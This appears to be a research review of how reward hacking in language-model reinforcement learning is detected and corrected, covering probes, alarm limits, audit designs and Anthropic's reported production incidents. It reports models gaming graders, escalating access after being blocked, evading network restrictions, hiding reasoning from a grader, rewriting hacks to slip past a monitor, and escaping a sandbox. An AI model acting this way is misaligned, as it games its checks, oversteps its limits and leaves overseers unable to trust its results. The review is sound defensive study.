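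Signals in the policy's internal activations appeared only four to seven steps earlier than signals from asking it questions. In an arithmetic experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the policy learned to copy a wrong number from the prompt because a faulty grader accepted it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, identified these hacks almost perfectly, but so did a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt. The probe did little better than chance before the policy started writing. This was a single run on a toy task with an obvious hack, so probes may add more where hacks are harder to detect from the output.

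*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that, within a single response, signs of hacking often appear in the activations before the final output. This could help a monitor interrupt the response, but it doesn't show that activations would reveal hacking earlier in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no outside judge. They have the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely those answers become when they remove the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It is useful for deciding when to stop training, but a 100-step margin is too wide for a precise alarm.

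Testing a grader before training starts can give some warning of harm. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each grader pairs of explanations with known true scores and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The padding-prone grader did so in 21% of cases, and the grader that checked only the decision did no better than chance. The results helped predict which runs would be harmed, especially when the grader also tended to overrate answers. The size of the harm was not the same with other training software.

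The share of hacks before training is a weaker guide to how soon hacking will become common. In *SimHack*, policies that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach a 50% hack rate. The paper's simulator, fitted to ten runs of a small model, predicted the median onset of hacking for a larger model under unseen training recipes with an average error of 11.3%. Fitting the simulator requires earlier runs in which people can already detect the hack.

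### Historical references inside training

Some methods use past rewards to correct the update. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that group means are misleading once zero-variance groups are dropped. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, the remaining groups of eight have an average pass rate of 17.6%, so a correct answer gets too little credit. Over all groups, including those with no variance, subtracting the group mean doesn't change the direction of the average update, so the correction mainly affects how much weight each prompt gets.

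Their method tracks a difficulty anchor, C, which it updates after each batch:

new C = (1 − η) × old C + η × batch pass rate

The factor η is larger when C has recently been unstable. The method treats a prompt as hard if its pass rate is below C. For hard prompts, it strengthens the advantages of correct answers and weakens those of wrong ones. For easy prompts, it does the opposite. The researchers report better results on five mathematics benchmarks.

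The difficulty anchor, C, gives a human observer little new information. It is a smoothed version of the training grader's pass rate, so it moves with the policy and includes the grader's mistakes. In the invented example, C would climb from 0.60 towards 0.95, and prompts solved by hacking would count as easy. If quality declined slowly, C would fall with it. Charting the current pass rate minus C could highlight sudden changes, but the raw pass rate would show them too.

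### Setting alarm limits from healthy runs

A team can set the limit above which it investigates a gap by using several earlier runs of the same recipe that a stronger check has confirmed as healthy. At each evaluation step, the team calculates the mean and standard deviation of the gap across those runs, then sets the limit a few standard deviations above the mean. This is better than a fixed limit such as 0.1, which doesn't account for differences between graders and tasks.

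The margin should be wider when there are fewer earlier runs. If gaps follow a normal distribution, a limit that healthy runs exceed 2.5% of the time is about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean of five earlier runs, or 2.4 above the mean of ten. If five healthy runs had an average gap of 0.05 at step 200, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit would be about 0.11, and the gap of 0.20 in the invented example would exceed it.

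Repeated checks produce false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations, a healthy run would cross a 2.5% limit at least once about 40% of the time. Requiring two crossings in a row reduces this to about 1%, but delays the alarm by one evaluation. The rule helps less in practice because real evaluations are correlated, and a run that is slightly high at one step tends to be high at the next.

Limits based on a single run are unreliable because the timing of hacks varies widely. *SimHack* repeated each of eight recipes ten times. Using five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in the other five gave an average error of 23.5%. More rollouts per prompt made hacking start earlier, and ordering prompts from easy to hard made hacking worse, so a changed recipe needs new limits.

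The checks must also be frequent enough to provide measurements from before hacking begins. In one experiment cited by *Checking the Checkers*, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps. A team that evaluated every 100 steps would have had only the initial measurement from before the hacking began in the fastest run.

Tian and colleagues set limits for individual answers. In their first experiment, they collected 1,000 trusted answers, used 70% of them to learn the normal difference between the two scores, and used the rest to set a cutoff that at most 5% of clean answers should exceed. This guarantee assumes that new clean answers resemble the trusted ones. They acknowledge that this may not hold during training, because training changes the answers.

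### How anchor sets go stale and leak into training

The same experiment shows how quickly a reference can go out of date. During training with STAR-GRPO, the average difference between the deployed and canonical scores moved from 2.7 to −7.5. An alarm based on the original difference would not have gone off if the difference had then risen by ten points.

Anchor sets also become less useful when the policy solves nearly every prompt, when the training tasks change, or when a company updates the model behind a hosted judge. A team can replace the set in parts and score the same checkpoint on the old and new versions to measure how much of any change in score comes from the new prompts. If the team saves the old answers, it can rescore them with a new judge to measure how much comes from the judge.

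If anchor prompts, close copies of them, or their reference answers leak into the training data, the policy can improve on the anchor set without improving elsewhere. Tian and colleagues therefore require separate prompts for calibration, training, development, auditing, and final evaluation, and new prompts for each recalibration.

Decisions based on the anchor set can leak information from it even if its prompts never enter the training data. Suppose a team picks the best of 20 equally good checkpoints by their scores on 300 prompts. If the errors are independent, the winner's score will be about five points too high on average. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns more generally that metrics used for early stopping or as penalties come under optimization pressure. The team can detect the problem with a second, sealed set that it uses only occasionally, because scores on the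 anchor set will rise faster than scores on the sealed one.

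## Auditing training samples with a stronger check

A team can also run a stronger check on the rollouts used in training, either to estimate how common hacks are or to change the rewards of the hacks it catches so that training stops reinforcing them. Estimating the hack rate requires a random sample of all the rollouts the grader accepted. To correct training with few checks, the team should instead check the rollouts where the next update would reinforce a hack most.

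### What reward a caught hack should get

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues studied audits as corrections. The grader, which they call the weak verifier, scores every rollout. A stronger check, the strong verifier, then examines some of the accepted rollouts to separate correct answers from hacks. In their LeetCode environment, where the policy can supply its own tests, an accepted answer receives a reward of a = 3.5 and a well-formed rejected answer receives b = 0.5.

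The obvious correction is to give a caught hack the same reward as a failure. The table shows the effects of this and other choices in a group of 16 samples, made up of 12 failures and four hacks, all of them caught.

| Reward for each hack | Advantages with GRPO (hack, failure) | Advantages without division (hack, failure) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68, −0.56 | +2.25, −0.75 |
| 2.0 (partial discount) | +1.68, −0.56 | +1.13, −0.38 |
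| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| −0.25 (small penalty) | −1.68, +0.56 | −0.56, +0.19 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68, +0.56 | −2.25, +0.75 |

When hacks get the same reward as failures, all 16 rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. Training no longer reinforces these four hacks, but it doesn't discourage them either, and it still reinforces hacks in groups that nobody audited.

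The reflected penalty, 2b − a, places a hack as far below a failure as the grader had placed it above one. This exactly reverses every advantage in the group, with or without division by the standard deviation. With the division, any reward below 0.5 for the hack has practically the same effect in this group, because standardization removes the size of the gap. For the same reason, a partial discount achieves nothing here. In a single run, a penalty of −0.25 also suppressed hacking.

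If the group also contains correct answers, the reversal is no longer exact. A caught hack still has the lowest reward in the group, so its advantage cannot be positive.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

Li and colleagues use a measure called hack mass to decide where to use a limited number of checks. For each group, they add up the advantages of all the hacks and divide by the group size K. The hack mass is the sum of these figures over the batch, and an audit should make it as negative as possible. The value of a label (one verdict from the strong verifier) is the reduction in hack mass from auditing a whole group, divided by the number of passes checked.

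In their simplest model, a group's k passes are all hacks with probability ρ and all correct otherwise. The value of a label is then

d_k = 2ρ √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K³k)) for k < K, and zero for k = K

With K = 16 and ρ = 1, a label is worth 0.47 in a group with one pass, 0.12 in a group with eight, and 0.03 in a group with 15. A hack that is the only pass in its group has a very large advantage, so reversing it changes the update most.

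The resulting rule audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked a fixed share of the batch's passes. Suppose a batch has 16 groups, of which four have 2 passes each, four have 6, four have 10 and four have 16. That makes 136 passes, so a budget of 33% allows about 45 checks. The rule audits all the groups with 2 or 6 passes, which takes 32 checks, and one group with 10. It audits a second group with 10 passes with a probability of about 29%, so that the average number of checks matches the budget.

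Li and colleagues proved that this order minimizes the expected hack mass if a label's value never rises with the number of passes. The proof covers designs that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone and give every caught hack the same reward.

### Results in the LeetCode environment

The LeetCode runs started from a 4-billion-parameter model that already hacked in about a quarter of its rollouts, and continued for 40 steps. The table gives the hack rate over the last ten steps. A range means the team ran the design with three random seeds.

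| Audit | Reward for a caught hack | Late hack rate | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 53.4% | 0 |
| Fewest passes first, 33% of passes | −2.5 | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Groups in random order, 33% of passes | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Eight random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| Eight groups with fewest passes per step | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| Eight groups with fewest passes per step | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |

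Under the low-pass-first rule, hacking fell to near zero within about ten steps. The rule used about half as many labels as random ordering because its budget was a share of the passing samples, and fewer samples passed as hacks disappeared. Both the order and the penalty were necessary in these runs. With the failure reward instead of the penalty, auditing low-pass groups first worked no better than auditing random groups.

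Even checking every passing sample did not reliably prevent hacking when caught hacks got the same reward as failures. Late hacking was 3.1% in a pilot run and 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three later runs. With the reflected penalty, it was zero in all three runs.

The hack rate that Li and colleagues used also understated how common it had become for answers to supply their own tests, because it left out those that also solved the problem. With random ordering, 84% to 95% of late answers supplied their own tests, compared with less than 0.4% under the low-pass-first rule.

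On held-out test problems, hack rates were between 49% and 62% with random ordering and at most 0.3% with the low-pass-first rule. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the two. The hacks had apparently replaced answers that would have failed anyway, so monitoring accuracy on the real tests would not have revealed them.

Checking 20% of passes was enough to curb hacking in two runs, but when 10% were checked, late hacking stayed at 40% and 45%. Raising the penalty to −11.5 while still checking 10% only delayed hacking. The rate fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, rose to 10.2% by the end and reached 44.9% within ten steps when training continued with a fresh optimizer. A larger penalty adds little because GRPO's advantages in a group of 16 cannot fall below −3.75.

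### Predicting whether an audit will work

For 39 runs, the team calculated the hack mass on about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint, with the planned audit applied. A negative value predicted that late hacking would end below 2%, and a positive value predicted that it would stay at 10% or more. The prediction was right in 33 of the 39 runs.

The most convincing evidence comes from 16 runs for which Li and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance. Thirteen predictions were correct, including that a 10% budget would fail and a 20% budget would succeed. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds. All 39 runs were spread across two environments and had similar designs, and the team did not compare the method with a simpler predictor.

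### Unbiased corrections and their noise

An alternative is to audit passes at random and enlarge each correction to make up for the hacks that the audit misses, a method called inverse-probability weighting. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle, an accepted answer earns 1.2 and the reflected penalty is −0.8. If the audit checks each pass with probability 0.28, a caught hack gets −5.94. The expected reward for a hack is then −0.8, the same as if the team had checked every pass.

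Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks this method. Suppose a group of eight has four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack. The large penalty inflates the standard deviation, so the caught hack gets an advantage of only −2.42, while the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each. The late hacking rate was 19.1% in a run with the division and 0.8% in a run without it.

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) avoid the problem in *Audit the group, not the patch*, a blog post on coding agents. As Li and colleagues describe the method, it corrects the advantages after standardization instead of the rewards before it. If the audit selects a group with probability q, its rollouts get

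new advantage = grader's advantage + (full-audit advantage − grader's advantage) / q

and rollouts in unselected groups keep the grader's advantage. In the earlier group with four hacks and 12 failures, the grader gives each hack +1.68 and a full audit gives it −1.68. With q = 0.25, a hack gets −11.74 if the audit selects its group and +1.68 if it doesn't, which averages −1.68. The estimate is unbiased but very noisy.

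Sakib and colleagues measured this noise on a fixed set of software-engineering attempts, without training a model. They preferred to audit groups with more passes because that reduced the variance of their estimates, whereas the low-pass-first rule is meant to find the groups where an uncaught hack gains most. This difference in purpose may not fully explain the opposite preferences, because Li and colleagues also chose audit probabilities to reduce variance, in Countdown-Code, and gave higher probabilities to groups with fewer passes. Which groups matter most for the variance probably depends on the task and on where the hacks are.

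The next table compares the methods in Countdown-Code, using a 3-billion-parameter model and the reflected penalty. The last column gives each method's accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems minus that of the low-pass-first run with the same seed, in percentage points. Random group order and the group correction that favoured low-pass groups used one seed each, and the other methods used three.

| Audit | Late hack rate | Held-out accuracy relative to low-pass-first |
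|---|---|---|
| Groups in random order | 50.1% | −5.3 |
| Inverse-probability weighting, no division | Below 1% | −6.1 to −11.8 |
| Correction of group advantages, equal probabilities | 0.4–2.2% | −8.0 to −11.5 |
| Correction of group advantages, favouring low-pass groups | 0.3% | −1.2 |
| Every pass checked | 0.1% (first seed) | −2.2 to +2.1 |

All the unbiased corrections suppressed hacking, but two of them reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the corrections and the way the method allocates audits, though they did not identify which part of that randomness causes it. The update from a full audit does not explain the loss, because runs that checked every pass stayed within about two points of the low-pass-first rule, which used 28% as many labels in the first seed.

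Hack rates and training accuracy also did not show a side effect. In one run with the group correction, 23% of held-out answers were unusable, almost all because the model reached the length limit.

### The assumption of a reliable strong verifier

Li and colleagues assume that the strong verifier is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the policy. These assumptions are reasonable in their two environments, where the strong verifier runs the problem's real tests or checks an arithmetic expression against the original numbers. An expert reviewer or a judge model used as the strong verifier makes more mistakes.

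If a team corrects rewards with a stronger check that still misses some hacks, the correction penalizes only the hacks it catches, so training would favour the ones it misses. If the team also used that check to measure the hack rate, the measured rate would fall to zero while the missed hacks became more common. The team therefore needs a different check to measure the result.

The study has other limits. The models were small, the runs covered only 40 steps after hacking had begun, and the strong verifier needed little enough compute to run on every rollout. Li and colleagues do not know whether hacking would return in longer training.

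### Why efficient training audits reach saturated hacks last

Li and colleagues do not discuss this consequence for monitoring, but their formula gives a label no value in a group whose 16 rollouts all pass by hacking. The audit would catch all 16 and give each −2.5, but the rewards would still be equal, so centring would remove the penalty and leave every advantage at zero. An audit meant only to make training efficient therefore gains nothing from checking such groups, although they contain the most thoroughly established hacks.

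This is an inference from the formula, which assumes that a group's passes are all hacks or all correct. If an all-pass group contains 12 hacks and 4 correct answers, the penalty separates them and a label is worth about 0.03. The low-pass-first rule would still check that group last. With a budget of 33%, the rule reaches all-pass groups only if they contain more than 67% of the batch's passes.

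The LeetCode runs that used the failure reward somewhat support this concern. As hacking spread, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to more than 80%. By that point, the eight groups with the fewest passes contained no more hacks than random groups did.

The policy can still unlearn a hack in groups that the audit never checks, because what it learns on one prompt affects its answers to others. That is probably how the low-pass-first rule brought hacking close to zero while checking only a third of the passes. But all those runs began with hacks in about a quarter of rollouts, so they do not show whether the rule would work after a hack had saturated most prompts. Standardizing rewards over the batch instead of the group would let the penalty discourage hacking even in a group where every rollout hacks, because the group's mean reward would then fall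 below the batch's.

### An audit designed for measurement

The share of hacks in a targeted sample is a biased estimate of the hack rate. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of the answers labeled under the low-pass-first rule were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% when the groups were taken in random order. The targeted audit therefore made hacks look more common among accepted answers than they were. Once hacks have moved into all-pass groups, the same audit would make them look rarer than they are.

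Checking more rollouts does not remove this bias. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes an audit that checks every case with a score above 0.5 and very few of the rest. If scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the audited average is close to 0.75 when true quality equals the score and close to 0.25 when true quality is one minus the score. The true average is 0.5 either way, so the audit could rank a worse system above a better one.

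A sound audit divides the accepted rollouts into strata by the number of passes in their group, samples at random within each stratum, and weights each hack by one over its sampling probability. The accepted rollouts should come from everything the policy generated, including the groups that dynamic sampling discards. The invented example below covers 1,000 groups of 16 rollouts, with 100 checks in each stratum that contains passes.

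| Passes in group | Groups | Accepted rollouts | Hacks found in 100 checks | Weight | Estimated hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | No checks | None | 0 |
| 1–8 | 300 | 1,200 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 9–15 | 200 | 2,400 | 20 | 24 | 480 |
| 16 | 300 | 4,800 | 60 | 48 | 2,880 |

The estimate is 3,480 hacks, or 22% of all 16,000 rollouts and 41% of the accepted ones. Without the weights, finding 90 hacks in 300 checks would suggest that 30% of accepted rollouts are hacks. If the team had sampled only the 500 groups that dynamic sampling keeps, it would have estimated a hack rate of 7.5% of rollouts. An audit that started with the groups with the fewest passes would have used all 300 checks on the stratum with one to eight passes, where only about a tenth of the accepted answers are hacks.

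All-fail groups cannot contain hacks, but a few checks there are still useful for finding correct answers that the grader rejected.

The estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points of all rollouts, and the all-pass stratum accounts for 84% of the variance. Neyman allocation, a standard method, gives each stratum checks in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Here it assigns 29, 78 and 193 checks, which reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points. The best allocation for measurement therefore puts most of the checks in the all-pass groups, which the training rule leaves until last.

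Every accepted rollout needs some chance of being selected, because weighting can't make up for a stratum that nobody samples. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on measurement error, warns that very small chances produce large weights and unstable corrections. If the team checked only ten of the 4,800 rollouts in all-pass groups, finding one more hack would raise the estimated hack rate by three percentage points.

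*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested the same principle on programs that identify patients from their medical records. In its simulations, reviewers checked every patient a program flagged but only a sample of the others. Ignoring this difference produced substantial bias across 162 scenarios, and accounting for the sampling design removed it.

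A team that wants both correction and measurement can run a targeted audit and a random one at once. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), a study of basketball refereeing, notes that a random audit alongside a targeted one gives unbiased estimates. The results of the random audit should go only into the logs, so that training doesn't penalize what that audit finds. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, that when training penalizes what a monitor detects, the policy can learn to hack in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may miss hacks later.

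### How many rollouts to check

If a share h of accepted rollouts are hacks, the chance that n independent checks find none is (1 − h)^n. With a hack rate of 5% and 59 checks, this is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%, so the audit has about a 95% chance of finding at least one hack.

| Hack rate among accepted rollouts | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
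| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of samples a team must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one hack is roughly three divided by the hack rate. If 59 checks find no hacks, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

Such a sample is enough to raise an alarm but too small to measure the rate well. If three of 59 rollouts are hacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Narrowing it to 3% to 7% takes about 460 rollouts. If the check detects only 80% of hacks, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the team needs to check 74 rollouts instead of 59.

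Even so, measuring takes far fewer labels than correcting. Checking 59 rollouts every ten steps would use 236 labels over 40 steps, while the low-pass-first rule used about 1,350 in the LeetCode runs.

### Correlated rollouts

The figure of 59 assumes independent draws, but rollouts from the same group are often alike. In the extreme case, a hack works on 5% of prompts and every rollout on those prompts uses it. Auditing four whole groups of 16 covers 64 rollouts but only four prompts, so the chance of finding the hack is 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%. Checking one random rollout from each of 59 groups brings the chance back to 95%.

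When the correlation is weaker, the survey correction described earlier gives the loss of precision. Li and colleagues audited whole groups. If each group has 16 rollouts and hacks within a group are as correlated as Xin's notation errors (0.530), the effective number of checks is the actual number divided by 1 + 15 × 0.530, or about 9. An audit of 60 such groups would take 960 checks but estimate the hack rate about as precisely as 107 independent checks. Hacks could be more or less correlated than notation errors.

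Auditing whole groups has an advantage for correcting training. If an audit checks only part of a group, it penalizes some hacks and misses similar ones at random, which adds noise to the update. For measurement, spreading the same number of checks over as many groups as possible is better.

Spreading checks across prompts does not help if the prompts are too similar. Fifty-nine coding problems that share one test harness may all have the same loophole or all lack it, so checking them reveals little about other environments. A team that trains on several environments therefore needs a separate sample from each.

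## How reward hacks were found in production training runs

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and environments with known loopholes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also described hacks that appeared while it was training models for real use. Where Anthropic explains how it found a problem, the evidence came from reading the model's output or inspecting the training environments. It does not attribute any missed hack to reward normalization in these accounts.

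Anthropic published the fullest account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, on August 31, 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company suspects that flawed training environments contributed to those incidents. In its experience, a disproportionate amount of misaligned behaviour comes from environments that allow cheating or that a model can't solve without cheating.

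### Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the Mythos Preview rollback

Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards, and Anthropic did not detect this until late in training. The company doesn't say how it detected the hacking. It has been building monitoring tools since then, first a few classifiers and most recently an automated review of every environment before and during training.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had picked up two habits. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the habit had spread to tasks that didn't. The model also added excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour and changed the environments so that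 it would not learn it again.

Both the caveats and the notes to the reviewer were visible in the text. The caveats probably made the logged reward misleading as a measure of honesty. If the honesty grader accepted them, its average score would have risen, and a chart of the raw score would have appeared to show the model becoming more honest. The notes may have been even harder to detect from the rewards, because they might not have changed the score at all on tasks without a reviewer.

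Finding the hacks early also meant that fixing them took little retraining. When a team discovers a hack late, as with Sonnet 3.7, it may have to return to a clean checkpoint and repeat most of the run.

### Reviewing several hundred thousand transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a more systematic search. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts across much of the training run. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

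Most notably, the model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut its task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The review flagged the model in about 0.2% of episodes for escalating its own access after being blocked, for example by opening a command shell from an interface meant only for pointing and clicking. Prompts telling the model not to do this did not always work.

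Hacks this rare would not show up on a reward chart, whether or not the rewards were normalized. If each successful download earned one extra point, a rate of 0.01% would raise the mean raw reward by 0.0001. By the rule of thumb for audits, a team would need about 30,000 random transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one successful download. A sample of 300,000 would contain about 30.

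A rare hack can matter because training may make it common. GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly when no other response in its group passes.

Reading transcripts can also miss some of a model's reasoning. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activations, it found signs in a small number of training episodes that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work. In one case, the model's reasoning included how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's written scratchpad.

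### How well the monitors work

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card in April, describes two safeguards. Before training, the company checks environments for possible hacks and for mismatches between what the prompt asks and what earns reward. During training, it monitors episodes. The environment check led to many fixes, but Anthropic has not measured what share of problems the check catches. It knows the check missed some, because the model trained on them.

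Anthropic did test a key component of the episode monitoring, by running it on a set of realistic reward hacks. It detected about 90% of them often enough that the company would have rated them a severe issue if they had emerged in training. The misses were of several kinds:

- The model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or looked for tasks that offered "free points".
- It stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.
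- It tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor put down to inefficiency.
- It used a hack that the prompt had described as permissible. Anthropic uses such prompts, called inoculation prompts, to make it less likely that hacking in training leads to wider misbehaviour.

The confident wrong answer is the most worrying of these, because it got past both the grader and the monitor. The 90% figure covers only hacks that Anthropic knew how to construct, so it can't be used to estimate how many unfamiliar hacks the monitor would miss.

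The company then took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less detectable. A single attempt lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold.

Anthropic considers the second version unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. When the monitor finds a problem, the company recreates it in a small separate evaluation and tests fixes there. It takes the training data for the fix from a source separate from both the monitor and the evaluation, so that the monitor remains useful as an independent test.

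A technical error weakened another safeguard by giving the code that computed rewards access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. It affected environments for computer use, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may teach it to leave out anything incriminating, which would make transcripts less useful for finding hacks. Anthropic doesn't know how much effect the error had.

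The same kind of leak happened again. According to a news summary on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic later estimated that it affected at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring that share below 0.1%.

### The April freeze

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new RL environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and hacks and misconfigurations appeared faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, set a specification that rewards and environments have to meet, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training.

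During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. This figure is not a hack rate, because it includes broken tasks and misconfigured environments as well as hackable ones, and the company gives no breakdown. It also counts environments rather than rollouts, and some environments may contribute far more rollouts than others.

Broken tasks encourage reward hacking because only a hack can earn reward on a task with no legitimate solution. The raw reward for that task would stay at zero until the policy found the hack, then rise as if the policy were learning to solve the task. Someone with a separate chart for each environment could spot this, but only if they knew that the task was impossible.

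Some flawed environments stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives. Others were never flagged. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects that working more closely with the people who build the environments will make the flags more precise. More sensitive monitors would not have been enough in the dismissed cases, since those environments had already been flagged, and might have made matters worse by giving reviewers more false positives to sort through.

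To see what these checks might be preventing, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that had either been hacked in an actual training run or been found hackable on review. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated company systems and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

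This is good evidence that heavy exposure to hackable environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about the summer's incidents, because a production run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause.

### What outside reviewers could check

Anthropic assessed its models again in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "somewhat unlikely" that its training processes had produced unknown pervasive misalignment, meaning a hidden fault that affects behaviour across a broad range of inputs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents. Webull's summary adds that a bug in the training data had taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours that it was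 meant to learn to flag. Anthropic caught and fixed the bug during training.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would detect a serious problem. He points out that Claude had unintended internet access in about 141,000 evaluation transcripts, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

Even that search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

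The scan was designed to find break-ins, so its results are little help in estimating how many reward hacks went unnoticed. Saving transcripts was still valuable, because it let a company search for a problem that nobody was watching for at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

In October, METR, an organization that evaluates AI risks, published an outside assessment titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. Reviewers would need the training logs, not just a company's report,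 to independently establish which signal first exposed a hack.

All the hacks described here come from Anthropic, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the developers of open models rely on the same signals. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it assessed the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might start operating outside their developers' control, not how the companies find hacks in training.

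### What a company would need to publish

Anthropic's accounts don't describe what the reward curves looked like when the hacks began. The curves may have shown nothing unusual, or they may have shown a warning that nobody noticed. Someone may also have noticed a warning that Anthropic left out of its accounts, which focus on behaviour.

A company could settle the question for a particular hack by publishing a few records that run from before the hack appeared until someone acted on it:

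- how the run normalized and filtered its rewards, and which charts the staff watched;
- the mean raw reward in the affected environments, with the shares of all-pass and all-fail groups, all measured before filtering;
- the hack rate over the same steps, which the company could work out afterwards by running a stronger check on saved rollouts;
- when each monitor raised a flag, and what the reviewers decided.

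The role of normalization would depend on what those records contained.

| What the records show | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The raw reward changed abruptly when the hack began, but staff saw only normalized values | Normalization delayed the discovery |
| The raw reward changed abruptly on a chart that staff had, and they overlooked it | The warning was available, so normalization was not the cause |
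| The raw reward rose just as it did in healthy environments | The policy had fooled the grader, and a chart of raw rewards would not have helped |
| The hack was too rare to move the average | Only a check of individual rollouts or environments could have found it |

The company would also need to publish the same curves for environments without hacks, because rewards can jump when a model learns a real skill.

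A company that wants to keep the true scale of its rewards secret for commercial reasons could still show every rise and fall. It could subtract one fixed number from every reward and divide the result by another, using the same two numbers for the whole run.
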